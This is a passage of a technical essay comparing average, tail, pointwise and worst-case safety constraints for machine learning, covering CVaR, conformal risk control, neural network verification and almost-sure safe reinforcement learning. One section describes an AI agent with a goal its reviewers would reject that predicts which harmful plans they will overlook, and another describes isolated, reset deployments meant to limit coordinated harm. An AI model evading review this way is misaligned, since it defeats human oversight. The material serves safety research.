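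Christiano's bound allows for this to some extent, because $\rho k$ covers the damage if every decision before retraining goes wrong. But it means nobody can judge the stakes from one decision. If a chatbot answers a million queries an hour and retraining takes a week, $k$ is 168 million, and a harm worth 10 pence per answer could add up to nearly £17 million before the first correction. Christiano also describes a slower danger. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, the world could deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which matters much by itself. Retraining wouldn't help, because nobody could tell which decisions to correct.

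The best reply to the irreversibility objection is that a system needn't cause catastrophes to learn about them. Plaut and colleagues let the system ask a mentor, such as a human driver or doctor, what to do. In the worst case, a system that rarely asks is still nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But they prove that, under two conditions, the system's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's while the share of decisions on which it asks for help falls towards zero. The conditions are that the mentor's way of deciding is learnable in the ordinary sense, and that an action that is safe for one input is probably safe for similar inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) pursues the same goal for the total amount of irreversible damage. Both goals are stricter than a small average, because the total must stay small however long the system runs.

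Developers can also try to make a deployment low-stakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how an AI company might do this for a system that does AI research. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection, runs for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the operators reset the data centre. The resets limit how many harmful actions the system can coordinate, and continued training is meant to keep its error rate below a stated level. The developer must then also argue that the system can't cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate. That argument has to rest on the isolation, the resets and the limits on what the system may work on, because an error rate doesn't measure how much damage an error can do.

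## The case for constraining the tail or each input

An average doesn't show how often violations occur or how large they are. A model can also satisfy a constraint on average while always failing on one group of inputs. Boero and colleagues point out that such a group may consist of particular users or operating conditions.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. A doctor uses a model to tell each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, as a range such as 10 to 15 mmHg. The ranges may be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. If 4% of patients are under 25, the model can reach 95% by being right for 99% of the others, but their accurate ranges don't help the young patients.

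In reinforcement learning, safe steps can also offset unsafe ones within an episode. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) notes that a limit on expected total cost permits a violation in every episode, provided the violations are small enough on average. Such a limit may be acceptable for a few seconds of speeding, but not for hitting pedestrians.

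### Limiting how often the cost is too high

A chance constraint directly limits how often bad episodes occur. Chen and colleagues require a system to stay within a safe set of states for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. By the union bound, a developer could also meet this requirement by setting a very tight limit on the average, but that would rule out some policies that the chance constraint allows.

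Chen and colleagues prove that, if the search covers every possible policy, using the tight average instead of the chance constraint loses at most about $\lambda\delta$ in reward. Here $\lambda$ is the final multiplier on the tight constraint, which measures how much reward must be given up for a little more safety. The tight average is therefore nearly as good as the chance constraint when $\lambda$ is small, but the difference may be large when $\lambda$ is large.

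Training on a chance constraint is awkward because an episode either exceeds the limit or doesn't. The learner gets no signal from a near miss, and has to fail before it can learn what failure is. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this with an algorithm, VaR-CPO, that looks only at the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance. If the mean is below the limit $d$, then

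$$P(C \ge d) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d-\mu)^2}.$$

Keeping the right-hand side at or below $\delta$ is the same as requiring

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta}-1} \;\le\; d.$$

For a tolerance of 5%, the mean has to be 4.4 standard deviations below the limit. If the costs were normally distributed, 1.6 would be enough. The van's costs have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so with a limit of 25 the inequality gives an upper bound of 80% on the probability of a bad trip, while the true probability is 10%. VaR-CPO would reject this van even though it satisfies the chance constraint.

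The variance depends on the square of an episode's total cost, which isn't a sum of separate costs for each step. VaR-CPO therefore keeps a running total $y$ as part of the state. A new cost $c$ raises the square of the total from $y^2$ to $(y+c)^2$, an increase of $c^2 + 2yc$, so a second of speeding adds more on a trip that already includes a lot of speeding. The algorithm also limits how much the policy changes in each update, which lets Tangri and Calliess bound the violation that one update can introduce. The bound is loose, since it contains a factor of 9,900 when the discount factor is 0.99.

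The clearest experiment with VaR-CPO is a small grid world in which the route with the lower average cost has the worse tail. A tile of deep snow always costs 2. A tile of ice costs 0.5, plus another 10 if the system slips, which happens 10% of the time, so its average cost is 1.5. Six tiles of snow would cost 12. Six tiles of ice would cost 9 on average, but there would be an 11% chance of slipping at least twice, which would bring the cost to 23 or more. An algorithm that limits expected cost and one that ignores cost both learned to take the ice. VaR-CPO, which had to keep the 95th percentile of the cost below 15, learned to take the snow.

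In a second experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to run fast with at most a 10% chance of draining its battery. With a large battery, VaR-CPO was the only method that never drained it, even during training. This is weaker evidence against averages than it looks, because the rival method with an expected-cost constraint was given a cost of 1 if the battery ran flat and 0 otherwise. Its average cost was therefore the probability of failure, so it had to satisfy the same chance constraint. It did worse because it got no signal until the battery ran flat, whereas VaR-CPO's signal included the energy used at every step. VaR-CPO had no failures, despite a limit of 10%, partly because Chebyshev's inequality is conservative.

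Tangri and Calliess prefer a chance constraint to CVaR when failure is all-or-nothing, as when a battery runs flat. When some failures are much worse than others, a chance constraint is not enough, because it limits the probability of failure but not its severity.

### Averaging over the worst cases

CVaR does take account of severity. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, it is the minimum over $\nu$ of

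$$g(\nu) = \nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big].$$

If $\nu$ rises by a small amount, the first term rises by the same amount, and the second falls by that amount times $P(C>\nu)/\alpha$. So $g$ falls as long as more than a fraction $\alpha$ of cases have a cost above $\nu$, and rises once fewer do. Its minimum is at the cost where the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases begins. There, $g$ is that cost plus the average amount by which the worst cases exceed it, which adds up to their average cost.

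For the van's worst 5% of trips, $g(0)$ is 200, $g(50)$ is 150 and $g(100)$ is 100. No trip has a cost above 100, so $g$ rises beyond that point, and its minimum, 100, is the CVaR.

The formula makes CVaR usable in training because, for any fixed $\nu$, $g(\nu)$ is the ordinary average of a transformed cost, $\nu + \max(C-\nu,0)/\alpha$. A gradient method can adjust the model and $\nu$ together. The formula is also useful for proofs because $g(\nu)$ is an upper bound on the CVaR for every $\nu$, although a badly chosen $\nu$ makes the bound loose.

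Constraining CVaR makes training noisy, because only cases that exceed $\nu$ provide a signal for reducing the tail, and the formula multiplies their excess by $1/\alpha$. If the tail is the worst 1% of answers, a batch of 100 contains about one useful answer, and its excess is multiplied by 100. The objection that a maximum makes training brittle therefore applies to CVaR too, and it is stronger when the developer chooses a smaller tail.

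### Comparing whole distributions

A developer who doesn't want to pick one tail fraction can compare the new model's costs with an existing model's across the whole distribution. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, do this with a method called RAD, short for Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of the new model's answers don't exceed, and $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ the same for a reference model. The aim is that

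$$Q_\pi(q) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(q) \quad \text{for every } q \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Under this relation, called first-order stochastic dominance, the new model is no more likely than the reference to exceed any given level of cost. It is therefore at least as good on the mean, on value at risk and on CVaR at every fraction. But this standard is only as demanding as the reference model, which in the experiments gave safe answers just 55% of the time.

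Dominance is hard to impose directly, so RAD requires instead that

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\, 0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is a chosen amount of improvement. The integral adds up the improvements and ignores any part of the distribution that gets worse. Suppose a new model's costs are 20 lower than the reference's over the best 90% of the distribution and 300 higher over the worst 10%. The integral is 18, which satisfies a requirement of 10, although the tail is far worse and the mean has risen by 12.

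An expected-cost constraint that required the mean to fall by 10 would reject this model. Any model that meets the expected-cost constraint also meets RAD's, because the fall in the mean equals the improvements minus the deteriorations. So in its unweighted form, RAD's constraint is weaker than the expected-cost constraint it replaces. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the deteriorations vanish. They report that these typically approach zero as training converges, but the constraint doesn't ensure this.

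RAD can also weight the quantiles, for example by counting only the worst answers, which aims it at CVaR, or by giving more weight to higher costs. Chittepu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with several weightings and compared each with Safe RLHF, which limits expected cost. A cost model judged which answers to ordinary test prompts were safe. GPT-4o-mini then compared pairs of answers to HarmBench, a set of prompts written to draw out harmful behaviour. The figures are averages over three training runs:

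| Method | Safe answers | HarmBench: better than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: worse than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, unweighted | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, one quantile (value at risk) | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, worst answers only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, power weighting | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weighting | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

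Emphasizing the tail seems to have helped more than comparing whole distributions. The unweighted version did about as well as Safe RLHF, as expected from the algebra. The versions that put more weight on high costs did somewhat better, though for CVaR the difference on HarmBench is smaller than the variation between runs. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, and its answers got lower helpfulness scores from the reward model. The power and exponential versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

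### Calibrating the tail of a finished model

Training a model to optimize a tail objective doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets a limit. Conformal risk control gives such a guarantee for the average by adjusting one setting on held-out examples, and *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) extends it to CVaR.

They fix a value of $\nu$ in advance, using separate data, and replace each loss $L$ with

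$$h(L) = \nu + \frac{\max(L-\nu,\,0)}{\alpha}.$$

They then apply the usual rule to the transformed losses. With $n$ calibration examples, a largest possible loss $B$ and a setting $\theta$, the rule accepts a setting if

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(h(B) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} h\big(L_i(\theta)\big)\Big) \le d.$$

This keeps the expected transformed loss on the next case at or below $d$. That expectation is $g(\nu)$, which is never below the CVaR, so the CVaR is also at most $d$. Like the ordinary rule, this one needs exchangeable examples and losses that change in only one direction as the setting increases.

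A guarantee on the tail takes more data than one on the average. With losses between 0 and 1 and a limit of 10%, the minimum number of calibration examples is nine for the average, 99 for the worst 10% of cases and 999 for the worst 1%.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on a battery that buys and sells electricity. A neural network predicts the next day's prices, a program plans when to charge and discharge, and the setting scales all the trades up or down. Larger trades increase the loss on a bad day and reduce it on a good one, so the ordinary rule doesn't apply. The CVaR version still applies because, with a suitable $\nu$, the good days don't affect the transformed loss.

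The method kept the CVaR within every limit tested, but stricter limits lowered the operator's score (profit minus penalties for battery wear and lost flexibility). When the average loss over the worst 10% of days was limited to 10, the score was 35.6. Applying the same limit to the worst 5% of days reduced the score to 21.5, and applying it to the worst 1% reduced it to 9.0. Some of this drop came from unnecessary caution, since the actual CVaR in the 1% case was only about 6.6. Fine-tuning the price predictor with the calibration step in the training loop raised the score by 7% to 23% on average.

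The weakest point of the tail guarantee is its assumption that no loss can exceed $B$. Yeh and colleagues set $B$ at 100 for full-size trades because no loss in their training and validation data was larger. A price spike unlike any in the data could cause a larger loss, which would violate the assumption.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies tail calibration to language models. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a version that keeps adjusting its threshold during use. Its experiments test this version on a stream of answers that grows steadily more toxic.

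### Learning with a constraint on every input

Because CVaR averages over the tail, it still lets some bad cases offset others there. A pointwise constraint prevents this, but a developer can check it only on sampled inputs. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) worked out what such a check shows about the inputs outside the sample.

Their rule is to choose the model with the lowest average loss on the sample, among those that satisfy the constraint on every sampled input. Let $v$ be the VC dimension of the set of candidate models, a measure of how many different patterns they can fit. If the losses are bounded, the rule succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the sample size $N$ satisfies

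$$N \ge K\,\frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $K$ is a fixed constant. Success means that the model's average loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable under the constraint, or lower, and that the constraint holds on all inputs except a set of probability at most $\epsilon$.

The formula has the same form as the one for learning with no constraint, so by this measure, imposing a requirement on each input doesn't make learning harder. But the theorem requires the constraint to hold only on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. It doesn't identify the exempt inputs, and they may all belong to the same group. An $\epsilon$ of 5% could exempt every patient under 25 in the medical example.

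A smaller $\epsilon$ requires many more examples because the formula squares it. With $K = 1$, a VC dimension of 1,000 and $\delta$ at 5%, an $\epsilon$ of 1% takes about 10 million examples, and an $\epsilon$ of one in a million takes about a million billion. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, and even finding one that satisfies the constraint on the whole sample can be difficult. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore also analyse a Lagrangian version, which solves a series of unconstrained problems.

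Boero and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the learned model's average loss should be neither much higher nor much lower than the true constrained optimum. A loss that is too low suggests a problem because the sample contains only some of the constraints, and the model may be doing well by violating the others. They show that this standard requires more than uniform convergence, the usual condition for learning, which means that sample averages approach true averages for all candidate models at once.

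Their counterexample can be restated for the van. Suppose the operator must choose a single speed $\theta$, as close to 1 as possible, that does not exceed the safe speed $x$ of any road, where $x$ lies between 0 and 1. Some roads have safe speeds arbitrarily close to 0, so the only correct answer is $\theta = 0$. An operator who has seen $N$ roads will choose the lowest safe speed among them.

If safe speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest in a sample of $N$ roads is about $1/N$, so the error shrinks quickly as the sample grows. But very slow roads may be extremely rare. If the probability of a safe speed below $x$ is about $e^{-1/x}$ for small $x$, the lowest in the sample is about $1/\log N$, which is 0.14 for a thousand roads and 0.07 for a million. The error would shrink even more slowly if slow roads were rarer, so no rate holds for every distribution.

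In both cases the chosen speed is too high on only about one road in $N$, so Chamon and Ribeiro's guarantee holds. With more data, violations quickly become rarer but may barely shrink.

Boero and colleagues explain the difficulty through the multipliers. Instead of one charge for the average violation, as in Safe RLHF, each training example $z$ has its own multiplier $\lambda(z)$. The best value is

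$$\lambda^*(z) = \frac{\text{how much the constraint at } z \text{ affects the optimum}}{\text{the probability of sampling } z}.$$

A hard example therefore counts for more in training, as if the data contained extra copies of it. A hard example that is also rare counts for even more. In the road problem, all the weight should go on a road with a safe speed of 0, but the sample will almost certainly not include one, so the multiplier would have to be infinite.

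Their remedy is to cap the multipliers at some value $\gamma$. They prove that learning then works at the usual rate, with an error that grows in proportion to $\gamma$. The cap also relaxes the constraint, because the model may now violate it wherever compliance would cost too much. With $\ell_0$ as the loss to minimise, $\ell$ as the constrained loss and $c$ as its limit, the capped problem is equivalent to minimising

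$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_0] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell - c,\, 0)\big].$$

The second term is the average overshoot multiplied by a fixed weight, and it resembles the rectified cost that Peng and colleagues use. The version of pointwise learning with the best guarantees therefore still penalizes an average, but one in which good cases can't offset bad ones.

Boero and colleagues tested both versions by training a model to predict whether a team of AI agents would solve a programming problem. Most of the training problems came from the MBPP collection, and far fewer came from HumanEval. The HumanEval examples had larger multipliers, as expected from the theory. With uncapped multipliers, nearly all test examples had a loss below 1.5, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of at least 22%. Ordinary training on the average loss left a longer tail of confident mistakes.

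With capped multipliers, accuracy on HumanEval improved by 10.0% relative to ordinary training. Accuracy on MBPP fell by only 0.7%, but the loss rose by 41.1%. Boero and colleagues regard this rise as a minor drawback because the model still got almost as many MBPP answers right. That view is reasonable if users need only a yes or no, but less so if they rely on the predicted probabilities, which became less accurate.

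### Why no method can promise coverage at each input

A constraint on each input could require a high probability of being correct, rather than certainty. Each patient would then have a 95% chance of getting a correct range from the doctor, whatever their age and medical history. Statisticians call this conditional coverage. Marginal coverage is the weaker property that 95% of ranges are correct across all patients, and standard conformal methods achieve it without assumptions about the distribution.

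No method can make the same guarantee for conditional coverage and still give useful ranges. If a method guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution, and patients' characteristics vary continuously, then its ranges must have infinite expected length for almost every patient. Barber and colleagues credit the proof to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014). A range that includes every possible blood pressure would meet the guarantee but give the patient no information.

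The reason is that however many records the doctor has, none belongs to a patient exactly like the new one. Unless the doctor assumes that similar patients respond similarly, the records can't rule out a completely different response from this patient. The theorem concerns prediction ranges, but the same problem arises when estimating a chatbot's failure rate on an untested prompt.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, in which the ranges must be right at least 95% of the time within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the group is defined. An easy way to ensure this is to make the ranges right for 99.5% of all patients. Even if all the errors fall within one group that makes up 10% of patients, the error rate in that group is at most 0.5% divided by 10%, or 5%. But the ranges then have to be much wider.

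Their main theorem is that any method that protects all groups of a given size, without assumptions about the distribution, must produce ranges about as wide as those from the easy solution. For groups of 1%, this means 99.95% coverage overall.

This result confirms that an ordinary constraint on the average can't protect individuals or small groups. But a much stricter constraint on the average is about the best protection available to someone unwilling to make assumptions or name the groups that matter.

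### Guarantees for chosen groups and similar inputs

Useful guarantees are possible for groups named in advance. A hospital can divide its patients by age and sex and calibrate each group separately, so that the ranges are right 95% of the time in each. But every group needs its own calibration data. With losses between 0 and 1, limiting the average loss to 1% under the conformal rule requires at least 99 examples per group, so a thousand groups need at least 99,000.

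Groups can also overlap, so Barber and colleagues give each patient the widest range that any of the patient's groups requires. They prove that these ranges stay close to the narrowest possible of this type when the VC dimension of the collection of groups is small compared with $\beta n/\log^2 n$, where $n$ is the number of calibration examples and $\beta$ is the smallest share of patients that a protected group can have. A natural choice is to protect every set of patients who are similar to some central case. If ten measurements describe each patient, this collection has a VC dimension of 11. When every group must contain at least 10% of patients, $\beta n/\log^2 n$ is about 12 for 10,000 examples, which is too close to 11, and about 520 for a million, which is large enough. If each patient were described by thousands of measurements, as prompts are in most numerical descriptions, the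 hospital would need far more data.

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, protect most neighbourhoods of similar inputs instead of all of them. They limit the root mean square of the error rate across neighbourhoods instead of its mean, which gives more weight to the places where the model does badly. A mean error rate of 5% allows up to a quarter of neighbourhoods to have an error rate of 20%, while a root mean square of 5% allows at most one in sixteen. The method achieves its limit exactly, with a finite sample and no assumptions about the distribution. In simulations where the ordinary conformal method already treated all inputs about equally, it didn't make the prediction ranges much wider. But it can still leave some neighbourhoods with high error rates, and each neighbourhood's error rate is itself an average over the inputs in it.

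Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026), in *ReCIRC*, keep the guarantee on the average but try to spread the errors more evenly. Their example is again the program that marks polyps in images of the gut. When a single threshold keeps the average share of missed pixels at 10%, the program misses a much smaller share on easy images and a much larger share on hard ones. Their method estimates how each image's share of missed pixels depends on the threshold, then chooses a separate threshold for each image so that all images have about the same estimated share. It calibrates that common share with ordinary conformal risk control.

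In the polyp experiment, the share of missed pixels stayed close to 10% at every level of difficulty. In all three synthetic and five real settings, the method had a lower average error in the worst group than the alternatives tested. The guarantee on the average holds even if the estimates for individual images are bad, but how evenly the errors are spread depends on those estimates. An unusual kind of polyp with few examples in the data may therefore still get the wrong threshold. Marcondes e Resende and colleagues provide a check that compares actual with predicted errors within groups. It can reveal the problem if someone defines that kind of polyp as a group and has enough examples of it.

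## The case for worst-case guarantees

Averages, tail limits and calibrated groups all assume that inputs are drawn at random from some distribution. A worst-case guarantee instead covers every input in a stated set. There are several reasons to want one, and each fits some systems better than others.

### Who or what picks the worst case

One reason to want a worst-case guarantee is that an adversary may choose the input. If one prompt in a billion gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, ordinary users will almost never type it, but someone who wants the explanation will look for it. How often the prompt occurs then matters much less than how hard it is to find. This applies to public chatbots, spam filters and malware detectors. It doesn't apply to the weather a delivery van drives in, because nobody chooses the weather to make the van fail.

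Another reason is that a single failure may be unacceptable. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, the largest high-frequency trader in US shares, released faulty trading software. Engineers fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, but the losses had already ruined the firm, even though nobody had attacked it. Strictly, this reason supports requiring only a very low probability of failure, not a proof that failure is impossible, since the owner of a dam can ignore a risk of one in a trillion. People turn to proofs because no feasible amount of testing can show that a risk is that small.

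The system may also look for cases where the constraint fails. Suppose ten people review every plan that an AI agent proposes, and overlook one harmful plan in a million. That is a good record if the agent's plans don't depend on what the reviewers overlook. But if the agent has a goal that the reviewers would reject, and can predict what they will miss, it can propose a harmful plan that they will overlook. The rarity of disastrous plans doesn't prevent this, because the agent isn't choosing plans at random. This reason for worst-case guarantees applies only to capable agents that plan. A program that marks tumours, for example, has no such goal and can't predict what its reviewers will miss.

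People sometimes confuse the case for worst-case guarantees with the worry that most of the models training could produce have bad goals. That worry calls for an estimate of probability, because training doesn't seek out the worst models. If half the candidates were harmless, the developer would have about a 50% chance of getting a harmless one.

Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. This is usually false, but a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Worst-case assumptions are riskier in machine learning because they can make a problem unsolvable. For example, a chatbot that had to be harmless for every conceivable prompt and every conceivable use of its answers might have to refuse everything.

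### Checking infinitely many inputs at once

A test checks one input at a time, but a developer can also calculate with whole ranges of inputs. Much of this work concerns neural networks that alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

The following network is small enough to check by hand. It takes readings $x_1$ and $x_2$ from two speed sensors, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes how far they disagree:

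$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The developer wants to prove that $y \le 1.5$ for all possible readings. Both readings lie between 0 and 1, so $x_1 - x_2$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of $h_2$, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This method, called interval bound propagation, is fast, and the range it gives always contains the true one. Here the range is too wide to prove the property, because the method allows for $h_1$ and $h_2$ both being 1, when at least one of them is always zero.

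Splitting the inputs into cases solves the problem. When $x_1 \ge x_2$, $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ equals $h_1$, which is at most 1. When $x_1 < x_2$, $h_1$ is 0 and $y$ equals $h_2$, which is at most 1. The two cases cover every pair of readings, so the property holds for all of them. Splitting can also show that a property is false. If the developer had asked for $y \le 0.9$, the search would have found a counterexample, such as readings of 1 and 0, where $y$ is 1.

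Each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative can double the number of cases. With 300 of them there could be $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Modern verifiers avoid most of this splitting by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. For $z$ between $-1$ and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ never exceeds the straight line $(z+1)/2$. Using this line for both parts gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1.$$

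The inputs cancel out, which proves the property without any splitting.

### From collision avoidance to image recognition

The case that established the field was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers trained 45 small neural networks to replace a table of advisories that took up more than two gigabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, from no turn to a strong turn left or right. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked properties of these networks over whole ranges of encounters. One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed.

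Each network has only 300 neurons, but the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The tools have since become faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the property held in 139 and found a counterexample in each of the other 47.

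The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track. The table gives its results on some of the other tasks.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small control systems | 1,000–4,000 | a safety condition holds in every state within bounds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
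| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | every point in a box around variants of a sentence gets the right class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | the label stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | the label stays the same when the camera moves very slightly | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | the label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly | 18 | 0 | 0 |

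The number of parameters is not the only obstacle, since the winner proved every property of the largest network but left more than a third of the checks on the small transformers unsettled. A more serious limitation is the set of inputs each proof covers. In the indoor task, the camera typically moves a hundredth of a millimetre. The image tasks cover small neighbourhoods of chosen photographs, because nobody can write down a formula for all photographs of a chair. The control task covers every state within its bounds, but each state consists of only two to six numbers. In the language task, another model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes that list as input.

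Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. The competition included networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using methods meant to make them easier to verify. One network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly and provably kept the right label on 66.0% when each pixel value could change by up to 2/255. For a network with the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

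Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. This happened 955 times for one early prototype and once for the winner. On the small transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks, compared with the winner's 123. ACT may be better at this task, but a false proof would be hard to catch because the task's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. Rounding also complicates verification, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but real networks round their numbers. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that others can check.

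### Certificates that rest on sampling

A verifier has to work through every layer of a network, but randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, which makes it practical for much larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, and two distributions that overlap heavily must produce similar votes.

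If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has probability at least $p > 1/2$, no change to the image smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

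The developer has to estimate $p$ from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, typically set at 0.1%. This differs from a guarantee that holds on average over inputs, because the randomness comes from noise that the developer adds. The certificate therefore covers an adversary who picks the worst possible change within the radius.

Sampling limits the size of the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the developer can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. Adding more noise extends the radius but also obscures the object. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' system gave the right label with a certified radius of 0.5 on 49% of test images. A change of that size, spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, moves each value by about a third of one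 brightness level out of 256.

### Why language models are harder to verify

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* why checking a chatbot on every prompt is infeasible. In the worst case, a verifier that can only query the model has to try every input in the set being checked. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about $10^{47}$ different ten-token prompts.

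A verifier that examines the model's internals can check many inputs at once, as in the example with two sensors. But it needs a compact description of the set of inputs, such as "both readings lie between 0 and 1", and there is no comparable formula for "every request for help with a weapon".

A developer could instead try to limit how sensitive the whole model is to its input. A Lipschitz bound $K$ ensures that the output changes by at most $K$ times as much as the input. The bounds for successive layers multiply, so 30 layers with a bound of 2 each have a combined bound of about a billion, which is too large to be useful. Agarwal and colleagues argue that training a model to have a small bound weakens its ability to focus sharply on particular words, and that the resulting certificates are too weak to make up for this. The bound also applies to numerical representations of words, and words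 with similar representations can differ considerably in meaning.

Their approach approximates the model with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with finitely many states that assigns a number, such as a probability, to each string of tokens. The construction covers a model with one layer, while chatbots have dozens. They also propose a statistical test of whether two distributions over strings match within a chosen tolerance. Even if the test could be applied to a larger model, passing it wouldn't give a worst-case guarantee, because the few strings on which the distributions differ could be the dangerous ones.

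### Safety with probability one

In reinforcement learning, a weaker but more attainable goal is to satisfy the pointwise constraint over whole episodes. Researchers call this "almost sure" safety.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, use a simple example to show that the best policy under a strict damage limit needs to remember how much damage it has already done. At each step an agent can go left, which earns one point and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. With a limit of five units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right. A policy without memory can't do this, because if it has any chance of going left at each step, it has some chance of doing so six times in a row. Its only safe choice is to go right immediately and earn nothing.

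If the limit of five applied only to the average damage, the best policy without memory would go left with probability 5/6 at each step. It would earn five points on average, the same as the policy that counts. But it would exceed five units of damage in about 33% of episodes ($(5/6)^6$) and reach 20 units in about 2.6%.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn this idea into a general method. They add the unspent part of the safety budget to what the policy can observe. If $z_t$ is the budget left at step $t$ and $c_t$ is the cost of that step, then without discounting

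$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t.$$

A van that has used 20 of its 25 allowed seconds of speeding can then drive more cautiously than another van on the same road that has used none.

The method then makes the penalty for overspending infinite. If a policy's expected penalty is finite, the probability of overspending must be zero, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. So any solution to the new problem with finite cost is almost surely safe. An ordinary learning algorithm can search for one without a Lagrange multiplier.

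Computers can't train with an infinite penalty, so Sootla and colleagues use a large number $n$ instead. They prove, under mild conditions, that the best achievable value approaches that of the original problem as $n$ grows. But for any fixed $n$, the penalty is again part of an average. If the penalty for overspending is 200, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it adds only 0.2 to the expected cost, so training may produce a policy that takes that risk to finish its task sooner.

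In experiments with a simulated pendulum, three learning algorithms stayed within the budget on every test run when they used the method, while versions with a limit on the average sometimes exceeded the budget. The tests used 100 runs, so this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. On a harder navigation task, a few runs still went over budget. In a task with two linked pendulums, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of bad runs, but raising it to 10,000 or more produced new ones, which the researchers attributed to numerical problems. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

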